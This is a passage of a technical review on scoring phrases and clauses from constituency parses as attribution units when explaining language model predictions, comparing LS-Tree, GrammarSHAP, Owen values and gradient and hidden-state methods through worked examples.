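# Constituency parses as attribution units in explanations of language model predictions

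## Attribution scores and the units they are given to

An attribution method explains a single output of a language model by giving each part of the input text an attribution score, a number that represents how much that part contributed to the output. The output may be a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or the next word of a generated text. Most methods score single words or the smaller pieces of text that models process. Some researchers have proposed also scoring phrases and clauses taken from a constituency parse, a tree that shows how the words of a sentence group into larger parts.

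A long negative film review shows the appeal of using phrases as attribution units. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tested attribution on models that generate text one token at a time, and the decisive phrase in this review was "very little positive". Several methods picked out "positive" or a word beside it, and "positive" on its own suggests the opposite verdict. The example is hand-picked, and the method that did highlight the whole phrase also scored tokens. Phrases can therefore show up in token scores when neighbouring tokens all score high, but nothing in a token-level method ensures this. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) makes the more general point that attribution methods find which units contribute to a prediction but don't settle which units an explanation should use.

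### Words, spans and constituents

Language models read text as tokens, which are often smaller than words, so even scoring a whole word often means grouping tokens. *TopEx* (2023), for instance, adds up the scores of a word's tokens. Parsers work on whole words, so using a parse with a language model requires matching the parser's words to the model's tokens. Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues did this in *GrammarSHAP* (2022) for BERT, a 2018 model that splits unfamiliar words into fragments.

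A span is any unbroken stretch of words, and a window is a span set by length or position, such as every run of five words. A constituent is a group of words that functions as one unit in a sentence's grammar. Linguists identify constituents with tests, three of which are applied here to "the old film" in the sentence "The critic liked the old film." Substitution replaces the group with a pronoun, as in "The critic liked it." Movement shifts the group elsewhere in the sentence, as in "It was the old film that the critic liked." The third test uses the group alone as an answer, as in "What did the critic like? The old film." The group "the old film" passes all three tests, while the span "liked the old" fails all three.

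Tests for constituency do not always agree. In "The critic liked, and the audience hated, the old film", the coordination test suggests that "the critic liked" is a unit, although most theories of syntax recognise no such constituent. Linguists run several tests and weigh the results, but a parser normally gives the explanation method a single tree in which the doubtful cases are already decided.

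That tree, the constituency parse, has the words as its leaves and the constituents as its inner nodes. It divides the sample sentence into "the critic" and "liked the old film", then divides the second part into "liked" and "the old film". A six-word sentence has 21 spans. Ten of them are nodes of this tree: the six words, two noun phrases, the verb phrase and the sentence itself.

A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on and has no phrase nodes. Here "critic" and "film" both attach to "liked", while "the" and "old" attach to "film". Some phrases can still be recovered, such as "the old film", which consists of "film" and everything below it. The verb phrase "liked the old film" can't be recovered this way because "critic" is also below "liked".

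### From masked text to a score

A perturbation-based explainer needs only the model's input and output. It masks parts of the text, runs the model on the rest and records how much the output changes. After many runs, it combines the results into one attribution score for each unit, which may be a token, a word, a phrase or a longer span. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also describes methods that use gradients or attention weights from inside the network.

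Much of the vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, with the units as players. A coalition is a set of units left in the text while all others are masked or removed. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the units in S are present, minus its output when none are, so the empty coalition always has the value zero. *LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) writes this as v(S) = f(S) − f(∅), where f is the log probability of a chosen class. If a chat model returns only text, its answers must first be turned into a number. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this by sending each shortened prompt to the model ten times and using the share of answers that meet a set condition, such as containing "no".

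Attribution methods differ in how they represent an absent word. Chen and Jordan replace missing words with zero padding or another placeholder. Mosca and colleagues first used substitute words from a background set of texts, but a separator token among them received high scores, so they switched to BERT's mask token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) substitutes plausible alternative tokens. The mask token suits BERT because BERT was trained largely to fill in masked words. Models that generate text from left to right have no mask token, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that they never learned to treat padding or zero embeddings as missing information. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard the value function, which scores the input when some words are absent, as often the most consequential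 choice in this kind of attribution. The choice matters as much for phrases as for words, because masking a whole clause may leave the model with text unlike anything in its training.

Once v is fixed, the simplest score is the leave-one-out difference: the value of the full text minus its value without the unit. This looks at a unit in only one context, with everything else present. The Shapley value looks at all of them. It is a unit's marginal contribution, the amount by which v changes when the unit joins, averaged over all orders in which units can be added. For a unit i in a set N of n units, the formula is

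$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. The scores add up to the value of the full text, and a unit that never changes the output scores zero. Of its two relatives in this literature, the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally and the Owen value admits only orders in which the members of a predefined group enter together.

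One example is a sentiment classifier applied to the phrase "not very good", which has the tree [not [very good]]. The following values are invented, and positive numbers favour a positive prediction.

| Words present | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not very | −1 |
| not good | −2 |
| very good | 3 |
| not very good | −2 |

Three words can enter in six orders. Each row of the next table gives the change in v at the moment each word joins.

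| Order of entry | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| not, good, very | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| very, good, not | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| good, not, very | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| good, very, not | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −2.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The three averages sum to −2, the value of the whole phrase, but they don't show how each word's effect depends on the order in which the words enter. The 0.67 for "good" averages increases of 2 or 3 when the word enters before "not" and a decrease of 1 when it enters afterwards. "Very" changes the output in only one of the six orders. A reader who sees only the three scores cannot tell that "very good" by itself was worth 3.

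The missing part is the interaction, which is a group's joint effect minus the sum of its members' separate effects. For "very good" it is 3 − 0 − 2 = 1, and for "not good" it is −2 − (−1) − 2 = −3. Shapley values divide these amounts among the individual words.

Leave-one-out differences for the same phrase are −5 for "not", 0 for "very" and −1 for "good", which sum to −6. "Good" now counts against the positive verdict, whereas its Shapley value counted in favour, although the model and the scored units are the same. Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods that use different units may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the units.

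The choice of units also affects how much computation an explanation takes. A text of n units has 2ⁿ coalitions. The film-review sentences that Chen and Jordan used average about 20 words, and a 20-word sentence has 1,048,576 coalitions if each word is a unit. Grouping the words into ten phrases would reduce that to 1,024. Explainers usually run the model on a sample of coalitions and estimate the rest.

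### Three jobs for a parse

A method can "use the parse" in ways that have little in common.

A parse can determine which coalitions the explainer runs through the model. The tree [not [very good]] has five nodes, including the single words, so an explainer that runs only nodes never tries "not very" or "not good". Chen and Jordan run the model only on the nodes, once each, then use least squares to find the word scores whose sums best match the node values. They also derive an interaction score for each node from the same fit. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) select coalitions with a dependency parse in *SyntaxShap*. Each coalition contains every word above a certain level of the tree and a selection of the words at that level, and the method averages a word's contributions over the allowed coalitions. They applied it to next-word prediction by GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The attribution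 scores still belong to single words, and the list of scores doesn't show that a parse was used.

The second step is to choose which units get scores. If the phrase "very good" is a unit, its words are added to or removed from the text together, and the phrase gets its own score. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) notes that a player can be a group of tokens, so the mathematics stays the same. GrammarSHAP produces a hierarchical explanation, which is a set of scores at several nested levels, by scoring the units at each level of a constituency parse, from single words up to whole sentences.

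Regrouping does change the game, however. With "not" and "very good" as the only players, the calculation no longer uses the value of −2 for "not good", because no permitted coalition separates "good" from "very". Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that scores from different groupings are therefore not directly comparable. They add that a group can score high because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually, and a reader cannot tell which from the group's score alone.

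A parse can also be used only to decide how finished word scores are combined and displayed. Adding the Shapley values of "very" and "good" gives 0.83 (exactly 5/6) for "very good", without running the model again. Mosca and colleagues compared their own method with a baseline that adds ordinary word scores up the tree in this way. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does something similar for sentences, but averages the scores instead of adding them, and notes that a perturbation method could mask whole sentences directly. Adding tends to favour long units when most scores have the same sign, and averaging removes that advantage. Neither provides any information about the model beyond what is already in the word scores.

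Many of these methods do only one of the three jobs, which limits what their results can support. If SyntaxShap's word scores are more faithful than those of competing methods, that is evidence for using grammar to choose coalitions. It provides little evidence about whether phrases are better units to score, because SyntaxShap scores only words.

### Where the units might come from

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Researchers often test it by removing or adding units in order of their scores and plotting the change in output. This plot is called a perturbation curve.

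Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Sun warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can still misrepresent how the model reached its decision and give users unjustified confidence in its output.

The usual first argument for using parse-tree nodes as attribution units is that people can understand them. Chen and Jordan argue that people are unlikely to accept arbitrary combinations of words as valid interpretations, but can make sense of the combinations that form nodes in a parse tree. A parse can also be produced before the model is run, so the model's behaviour cannot influence the choice of units. This independence is the main reason for doubt too, because the tree for a sentence is the same whichever model is being explained, and a model may combine the words in some other way. The tree itself can be disputed. People can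 answer "Was the film good?" with "Not very", yet the parse [not [very good]] has no node for those two words.

A rival approach derives the groups from the model's behaviour. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) starts with single words and repeatedly merges neighbours that interact strongly, so the tree is a result of the analysis. With the invented values, the simple interaction measure above gives 1 for "very good" and 0 for "not very", so a procedure that merged by this measure would join "very good" first, as the grammar does. But the strongest interaction between two words in the phrase is the −3 between "not" and "good", which are not adjacent, so neither this procedure nor the parse can group them without "very". Boyle and colleagues describe later work that no longer requires the words in a group to be adjacent, because current architectures can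 link words that are far apart.

Others see no need for either kind of tree. Words are familiar and require no parser. Sentences suit long prompts, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes token scores as noisy and uses sentences instead. The best unit size may depend on the method. In a small comparison on 20 conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Tokengeist* (2026) found that sentences worked better than words for attention-based scores but worse for the AttnTrace method. Boyle and colleagues let the user choose the units, who can start with sentences and then mark the phrases that matter for their question. In their example, a developer wants to know whether GPT-4o mini advised a customer against a restaurant for the right reason. Sentence scores point to the relevant part of the text, and the developer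 then isolates "signature and only dish" to check that the advice reflected the fact that the restaurant serves only raw meat.

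## The case for scoring the nodes of a parse tree

Supporters of parse-based units start from compositionality, the principle that a sentence gets its meaning from its parts and the rules that combine them. In "The critic liked the old film", "old" modifies "film", "the old film" is the object of "liked", and the whole verb phrase describes the critic. Chen and Jordan want explanations to measure how a model handles those combinations, which a list of word scores leaves out. Mosca and colleagues find it unintuitive to score words alone, because a word's neighbours can drastically change its message and sentiment.

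If a model also builds its prediction phrase by phrase, the prediction should change direction at nodes of the parse tree. A score for the node "not very good" could then show where the model reverses "very good". The argument assumes that the model works this way. It also assumes Chen and Jordan's claim about what readers will accept, which they did not test in a study with readers.

The argument that scoring nodes takes less computation is easier to check. If every inner node has at least two children, a tree over n words has at most 2n − 1 nodes. A 20-word sentence has at most 39 nodes, but more than a million coalitions of words. *SCAR* (2025) applies the same reasoning to training chat models, where a reward model usually gives one score to a finished answer. The method divides that score among parts of the answer, which are constituents from a parse when the answer is of medium length.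 Grouping the words lets the reward model run fewer times. The phrase scores go to a training algorithm, so it doesn't matter whether people find them natural.

### Word scores fitted to the nodes

The name LS-Tree is short for least squares on parse trees. With T as the set of nodes and ψᵢ as the score of word i, the method fits the word scores to the node values by solving

$$\min_{\psi}\sum_{S\in T}\Bigl[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\psi_i\Bigr]^2$$

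The tree [not [very good]] has five values: −1 for "not", 0 for "very", 2 for "good", 3 for "very good" and −2 for the whole phrase. No set of three word scores can match all five. Scores of −1, 0 and 2 fit the single words exactly but add up to 1 for the whole phrase, where the model gives −2. The least-squares fit is −2.375 for "not", −0.125 for "very" and 1.875 for "good".

These scores sum to −0.625, less than a third of the prediction, while the Shapley values of the same words sum to the full −2. LS-Tree scores could also be made to sum to the prediction. Chen and Jordan base their proof on a theorem by Ilya Katsev that requires the scores to sum to the value of the full text, but they drop that requirement. Keeping it would give scores of −3.2, −0.4 and 1.6.

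The LS-Tree score for "very" is also odd because it is negative, even though adding "very" raises the output in one of the four possible contexts and leaves it unchanged in the other three. The low value of the whole phrase lowers the scores of all three words, including "very", which does not contribute to that low value. If "very good" had the value 2 instead of 3, adding "very" would not change the output in any context, and LS-Tree would give it a score of −0.375.

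### The link to the Banzhaf value

Chen and Jordan justify the fit with a theorem about the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. For a text of n words N, the value of word i is

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

In the example, "not" changes the output by −1, −1, −4 and −5, so its Banzhaf value is the average, −2.75. The values of "very" and "good" are 0.25 and 0.75, which brings the total to −1.75. Banzhaf values need not add up to the value of the full text, so they lack the property that Naudot and colleagues call efficiency.

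The Banzhaf value has a different property that suits phrases. If two words merge into one player, the new player's value is the sum of the two words' values. For example, "very good" as a single player has a Banzhaf value of 1, the sum of 0.25 and 0.75. Chen and Jordan list this among the four properties that define the Banzhaf value. Another is that a word whose marginal contribution is always the same receives that contribution as its value, so a word with no effect receives zero.

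Chen and Jordan extend the Banzhaf value to the case where only the tree nodes have values. They prove that the LS-Tree value is the only scoring rule that meets two conditions. First, the rule must equal the Banzhaf value whenever every set of words has a value. Second, adding a missing set of words, with the sum of its words' current scores as its value, must not change any scores.

The model supplies the values for sets of words inside the tree, and linear extrapolation supplies the rest. In the example, the two sets outside the tree are "not very" and "not good". Extrapolation gives "not very" a value of −2.5, while the model gives it −1. Extrapolation gives "not good" an almost neutral −0.5, while the model gives it −2, the same as the full phrase.

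The numbers are invented, but the difficulty is general. In a 20-word sentence, extrapolation would have to supply more than 99.99 per cent of the coalition values. It also leaves out interactions that the method has already measured. Suppose "very good" appeared in a longer sentence and an off-tree coalition combined it with a distant word. With the scores above, extrapolation would assign "very good" 1.75, even though the model gave 3 when it ran on that phrase. The extrapolated values can't reveal this error because they are calculated from the scores.

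Chen and Jordan use extrapolation to define the worth of word combinations that aren't nodes of the tree, and they don't claim that it predicts the model's output for them. A node's text also tends to read like normal language, whereas many of the other combinations would be strings that never appeared in the model's training data. Both points support leaving those combinations out, but they don't give the scores the properties of the Banzhaf value. LS-Tree can give a non-zero score to a word with no effect, as shown above, and merging "very" and "good" into one player changes their joint score from 1.75 to 1.67.

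The LS-Tree equation can give scores that differ from the Banzhaf values even when every coalition has a value. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, restate the result by Hammer and Holzman that Chen and Jordan use in their proof. Banzhaf values are the word coefficients of the best linear fit over all coalitions, and that fit includes a constant term. The LS-Tree equation has no constant term. Applied to all eight coalitions of the example, it gives −2.375, 0.625 and 1.125, each 0.375 higher than the Banzhaf value. The difference is always the same for every word in a text, so the ranking of the words doesn't change, but a score near zero can change sign. The difference is zero when the fitted constant is zero.

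Least squares is also only one of several ways to turn node values into word scores, and the parse alone does not determine which to use. Naumova's *Solidary Solutions to Games with Restricted Cooperation* examines a family of solutions for games in which only some coalitions have values. The family includes the least-squares solution, several versions of the nucleolus, and a solution based on weighted entropy.

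### Interaction scores for the phrases

The word scores don't show what happens at the inner nodes, which was the reason for using a tree. Chen and Jordan recover this information using the idea behind Cook's distance, which measures how far a regression's coefficients move when one data point is left out. In LS-Tree, each node is a data point and the word scores are the coefficients. If leaving out an inner node changes the word scores a lot, that node must have a value that its smaller parts do not explain.

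To score a node, the method first removes all its ancestors, because omitting only the node would leave its words in every larger phrase above it. It then fits the word scores with the node and again without it. The signed version adds up the changes in the word scores, and the absolute version takes the Euclidean distance between the two sets.

To score the "very good" node in the example, the method first removes its ancestor, the node for the whole phrase. The remaining four nodes give "very" a score of 0.33 and "good" a score of 2.33. Without the "very good" node, they are 0 and 2, so the signed interaction is 2.67 − 2 = 0.67. The whole phrase has no ancestors to remove. The word scores sum to −0.625 with its node and 1.67 without it, so its signed interaction is about −2.29. The positive sign matches "very" strengthening "good", and the negative sign matches "not" reversing the result.

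The size of these scores is harder to interpret. The smaller nodes predict 1.67 for the whole phrase and the model gives −2, so the surprise is −3.67. The signed score is five-eighths of that. For "very good" the surprise is 1, and the signed score is two-thirds of it. These fractions depend only on the shape of the tree, so equal surprises in differently shaped phrases get different scores. Single words aren't scaled down, because Chen and Jordan give each leaf the model's output for that word alone. A word with an output of 1 therefore scores 1, while a surprise of 1 in a two-word phrase scores 0.67 in the signed version and 0.47 in the absolute version.

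The calculation takes little compute. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of words, and the algebra grows with the cube of that number, because the algorithm works down from the top of the tree and updates the previous fit instead of solving each one from scratch. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset average about 326 words, so a review of that length needs at most roughly 650 model runs. For texts with several sentences, Chen and Jordan parse each sentence separately and join the trees under one extra node. They do not consider interactions between sentences in their experiments.

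### Experiments on four sentiment models

Chen and Jordan tested four models in their LS-Tree paper, which AAAI published in April 2020. The newest was BERT. The others were a linear bag-of-words model, which adds up word weights and ignores order; a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words; and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the words in order in both directions. They trained the models to classify film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), full IMDB reviews and Yelp reviews, and used the Stanford parser to produce the trees.

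"LS-Tree: Model Interpretation When the Data Are Linguistic" first measures how far each model departs from linear behaviour by correlating its LS-Tree scores with the word weights of a linear bag-of-words model. BERT had the lowest average correlations, at 0.47 on SST, 0.32 on IMDB and 0.48 on Yelp, and the paper concludes that it is the most nonlinear of the four models. But a second linear model with different word weights would also correlate imperfectly with the first, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a model combines words in a nonlinear way.

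The interaction scores provide more direct evidence. The sentence "Funny but perilously slight" had a correlation of 0.94, which suggests almost linear behaviour. Yet BERT's highest signed interaction in that sentence was at the node joining "funny" to "but perilously slight". Chen and Jordan also found that BERT's strongest interactions lay higher in the tree, on average, than those of the other models they compared. A bag-of-words model has no interactions at any inner node.

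Chen and Jordan used "but" and "not" to test whether a model links a word of contrast to the phrase it modifies. For each such word, they took the interaction scores of the word itself and of its parent node, the phrase that contains it. They divided each score by that of an average node, so a ratio of 1 is average.

| Dataset | Model | Parent of "but" | "But" alone | Parent of "not" | "Not" alone |
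|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Convolutional | 1.69 | 1.44 | 1.67 | 4.59 |
| SST | LSTM | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1.75 | 2.58 |
| SST | BERT | 2.15 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 4.38 |
| IMDB | Convolutional | 3.44 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 2.22 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 3.09 |
| IMDB | BERT | 3.39 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 2.06 |
| Yelp | Convolutional | 2.45 | 0.93 | 2.29 | 3.47 |
| Yelp | LSTM | 1.71 | 1.68 | 2.17 | 5.95 |
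| Yelp | BERT | 2.45 | 0.66 | 1.38 | 2.11 |

The parent of "but" scores above average in all nine rows, and higher than the word alone, as the advocates would expect, because "but" contributes little until it joins two parts of a sentence. The word "not" scores higher than its parent in eight of the nine rows. Chen and Jordan see this as a fault in the models, which treat "not" as negative in itself, perhaps because it occurs more often in one class of review than in the other. However, part of the difference may come from the measure, which scales down the surprise at a phrase but not at a single word. A model could therefore respond equally strongly to both and still get a higher score for the word.

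Results for rarer contrast words are less consistent. For BERT on Yelp, the parent node's ratio is 0.10 for "whereas" and 0.33 for "except", both far below average, but the ratio for the parent of "although" reached 1.74 on IMDB.

The word "while" is a useful test case because it can express either contrast or time. Chen and Jordan chose three Yelp reviews, one in which it expresses contrast and two in which it expresses time. For BERT, the parent of "while" scored 2.17 times the average in the contrast review and less than 0.1 times the average in the other two. They state that the convolutional network and the LSTM also scored above average for contrast and below average for time, but their own figures show the LSTM at 1.76 times the average in one of the two time reviews. Three examples can illustrate how the score is used, but they can't establish how often it separates the two meanings.

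In their last experiment, Chen and Jordan used the interaction scores to detect overfitting, which occurs when a model learns the noise in its training data. In overfitted models, the scores varied more within test texts than within training texts. They tested this difference statistically on 300 texts from each set, shuffling the texts between the sets 50,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce the same difference. The p-value fell below 0.05 when the convolutional network, the LSTM and BERT began to overfit. The test needs no labels, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training without holding back labelled data.

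These experiments all compare models on the same kind of tree. None replaces the parse with random trees or fixed windows, though these might have revealed the same nonlinearity and signs of overfitting. The results show that node scores can detect real differences between models, but not that grammatical nodes detect them better than other spans would.

### Phrases as players

GrammarSHAP gives phrases their own attribution scores. It extends KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to estimate Shapley values. Like LS-Tree, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the language model's outputs for masked texts. This works because, as Marichal and Mathonet describe, the least-squares solution is the Shapley value when the coalitions are suitably weighted and the scores are forced to sum to the value of the full text.

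Mosca and colleagues take the tree from the Berkeley Neural Parser and give KernelSHAP the groups at one level at a time. KernelSHAP tests each phrase in many contexts, whereas LS-Tree runs the model on the phrase alone. For example, "very good" scores 3 alone, but adding it when "not" is present changes the output by −1. In the two-player game with "not" and "very good", the Shapley value of "very good" is the average of 3 and −1, which is 1. The value of "not" is −3, the average of −1 and −5.

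The word-level Shapley values of "very" and "good" sum to only 0.83. The score for "not" also changes, from −2.83 to −3, although it is a single word at both levels. A reader who moves up one level in the explanation would see that score change for no visible reason.

The discrepancy comes from an interaction among all three words. After subtracting the effects of the single words and the pairs, −1 of the whole phrase's value remains, and Shapley values divide this remainder equally among the players. "Very" and "good" together receive two-thirds of it when each word is a player, but only half when "very good" is a single player. This difference of one-sixth is the gap between 0.83 and 1. Interactions between pairs of words never cause such a gap, so exact group scores equal the sums of exact word scores unless the model combines three or more words at once, with at least two of them in the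 same phrase.

Additive KernelSHAP, a simpler baseline, scores each word and then sums those scores up the tree. For a model with only pairwise interactions between words, it would give phrases the same scores as GrammarSHAP. When interactions involve three or more words, GrammarSHAP's group calculation includes information that the sums don't.

Mosca and colleagues compared GrammarSHAP and Additive KernelSHAP with PartitionSHAP, the explainer that the SHAP software library recommended for sentiment analysis of text. They explained predictions from two variants of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, already trained on IMDB and SST reviews. On a laptop, they timed the explanations of ten texts from each dataset. PartitionSHAP averaged 2 seconds, GrammarSHAP 183 seconds and Additive KernelSHAP 3,554 seconds (about an hour).

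GrammarSHAP was about 19 times faster than the additive baseline, mainly because it used mask tokens instead of background texts. Mosca and colleagues credit this switch with a 60-fold increase in speed, because the explainer no longer has to repeat its runs for each background text. Using the parse adds work, since the explainer has to score several levels of the tree. Their comparison doesn't include an additive baseline with mask tokens, which would have shown the separate effect of the parse.

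The comparison of quality has the same problem. Mosca and colleagues show explanations of mixed reviews that DistilBERT classified as negative. GrammarSHAP highlighted both positive and negative parts, Additive KernelSHAP found no contributions that opposed the prediction, and PartitionSHAP grouped the text too coarsely to pick out details within a sentence. But an early version of GrammarSHAP that used background texts had also highlighted only the groups that agreed with the prediction, and they fixed this by switching to mask tokens. The improvement over Additive KernelSHAP may therefore come from the masking.

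Mosca and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was only qualitative and would have benefited from numerical measures of explanation quality. On a poster about the method, they state that they still need to evaluate faithfulness quantitatively.

### Scores that agree across levels

The Owen value is one way to keep word scores and phrase scores consistent. It uses only orders in which the members of each group enter consecutively. For the groups "not" and "very good", four of the six orders qualify. In the other two, "not" enters between "very" and "good".

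| Order of entry | not | very | good | very + good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| not, good, very | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| very, good, not | −5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| good, very, not | −5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average (Owen value) | −3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The scores of the words in "very good" now sum to the phrase's score of 1, and "not" has the same score at both levels. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) describes the calculation as finding each group's contribution and then dividing it among the group's members. This would suit a display in which a reader opens a phrase to see its words, because the word scores would always add up to the phrase's score.

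A full parse has groups inside groups. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) identifies the Winter value as the extension to such nested structures and notes that machine-learning researchers had not yet used it. *ShapBPT* (2026) has since applied the idea to images, calculating Owen values over trees of image regions and using only coalitions that don't split groups in other branches. In its example, six players are divided into groups of two, three and one. Calculating the Owen value of a player in the pair takes eight marginal contributions, compared with 32 for its Shapley value.

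How much computation Owen values save depends on the shape of the tree. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, calculate that a balanced hierarchy reduces the computation from exponential to polynomial. In a balanced binary tree over 16 words, for example, each word needs 16 marginal contributions, whereas its Shapley value needs 32,768. English parse trees are rarely balanced, because much of a sentence tends to nest towards its right-hand end. If every phrase consisted of one word followed by a smaller phrase, the last of the 16 words would still need all 32,768. The tree [not [very good]] has this shape, and its Owen values use all eight coalitions. The tree for "The critic liked the old film" is between these extremes, and its Owen values use 36 of the 64 coalitions. LS-Tree runs the model on only the ten nodes.

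Agreement between levels has another drawback. Naudot and colleagues point out that Owen values add up to the value of the full text but do not satisfy symmetry, the principle that two players with identical effects should get identical scores. Two occurrences of "dull" in different clauses of a review can get different scores because they belong to different phrases, even if the model treats them the same way.

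Zhou and colleagues also warn that how well Owen values work depends critically on how the groups are defined. They worked with images and tabular data, but the example shows that this also holds for text. Suppose a parser wrongly returned [[not very] good]. The Owen value of "good" would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, and that of "not" would rise from −3 to −2.75. The LS-Tree scores would change much more, from 1.875 to 0.875 for "good" and from −2.375 to −1.375 for "not". This is because LS-Tree would no longer run the model on "very good".

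## Other explainers that take their units from a parse

LS-Tree and GrammarSHAP mask words and rerun the model, so their scores depend on how the model handles text with missing words. Other explainers get phrase scores from the model's internal states or gradients, or train the model to produce them. These methods require access to the model's internals, which developers don't have if they can only send it prompts.

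### Phrase scores from hidden states

A recurrent neural network processes a text one word at a time, and with each word it updates the hidden state, a vector that summarizes the text so far. In *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) use these updates to score words and phrases. Their method, REAT, works on the LSTM, the GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and a bidirectional GRU.

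At word t the network keeps a fraction αₜ of the old state and adds new evidence eₜ, so hₜ = αₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. After the last word T, a set of weights W_c converts the state into the output for class c. REAT credits each word with the evidence it added, minus whatever share of it the network forgets later. With K(a, b) as the product of the kept fractions from word a to word b, or 1 if no words remain, the score of word t is

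$$S(x_t)=W_c\bigl[K(t+1,T)\odot e_t\bigr]$$

For a phrase that runs from word q to word r, the method compares the states before and after the whole phrase:

$$S(x_{q\ldots r})=W_c\Bigl[K(r+1,T)\odot\bigl(h_r-K(q,r)\odot h_{q-1}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Suppose a network's hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, and its output weight is 1. These invented values show what happens as the network reads "not very good".

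| Word | State after the word | Fraction of old state kept | REAT score | Plain change in state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | – | −0.4 | −1 |
| very | −1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| good | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Both sets of scores sum to the output of −2. The last column shows scores from a simpler method that Du and colleagues use as a baseline. This method overstates the role of "not", because the network has discarded 60 per cent of that evidence by the end.

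"Good" gets a strongly negative score here because the network has already processed "not" when it reaches "good", and the new evidence depends on the old state. REAT therefore assigns the joint effect of two words to the later one. A bidirectional GRU has a second network that runs backwards, where REAT assigns the joint effect to the earlier word.

The phrase formula gives "very good" a score of −2 − 0.4 × (−1) = −1.6, which is the sum of its word scores, −0.1 and −1.5. A phrase score always equals this sum, because the intermediate states cancel when the word scores are added. Whatever REAT captures of a combination such as "not dislike" is therefore already in its word scores, although Du and colleagues use that phrase's positive effect as an example of what a list of word scores would miss. They also compare REAT with methods that can only score phrases and sentences by adding up word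 scores. Since REAT's phrase scores are equivalent to such sums, any advantage over those methods has to come from better word scores.

For the LSTM, the update rule holds only approximately. The fraction of earlier evidence kept becomes the forget gate multiplied by the ratio of the current output gate to the previous one. If this product is greater than 1, the "forgetting" term makes earlier evidence larger. The scores still sum to the output because the method counts whatever the kept fraction doesn't account for as new evidence.

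Du and colleagues propose choosing which phrases to show by taking rows of non-overlapping phrases from a parse tree, because scoring every span would give the reader too many overlapping pieces. Their implementation is simpler and uses patterns over parts of speech to cut a sentence into noun chunks and verb chunks. The result has two levels (words and phrases) or three (words, phrases and clauses). Their patterns cut "The movie doesn't serve up lots of laughs" into "the movie", "doesn't serve up" and "lots of laughs". In a standard analysis, "doesn't serve up" is not a constituent, because the verb phrase also contains the object.

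Here the parse is used in the third way, to combine and display finished word scores. In one example, an LSTM classified a longer version of that sentence as negative with 99.46 per cent confidence. The word "does" counted against the negative prediction, while "doesn't serve up" counted strongly for it. The display is easier to follow than a row of word scores, but the sign changes only because the other words in the chunk outweigh "does".

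The paper's clearest diagnosis of an error needed only word scores. An LSTM classified a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97 per cent confidence, and REAT showed that "terribly" contributed most to that prediction. Du and colleagues then found that, in other texts, "terribly" counted against a positive prediction as consistently as "terrible" did. A single score for "terribly charismatic" would have combined the misleading word with a positive one.

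### Gradients for groups of words

*Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) scores the nodes of a constituency parse using gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes as its input changes slightly. The method moves all the vectors that represent the words along a straight line from a neutral baseline to their actual values. At each step, it measures how fast the output would change if only one group of words' vectors moved, then averages these rates over the path.

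Each node's average, written IDG(T) below, becomes a "dividend", a term from cooperative game theory for the amount a group adds beyond what its subgroups contribute. With M as the set of parse nodes, the dividend of a node T and the value of a phrase S are

$$d(T)=\frac{|\mathrm{IDG}(T)|}{\sum_{U\in M}|\mathrm{IDG}(U)|},\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\in M,\;T\subseteq S}d(T)$$

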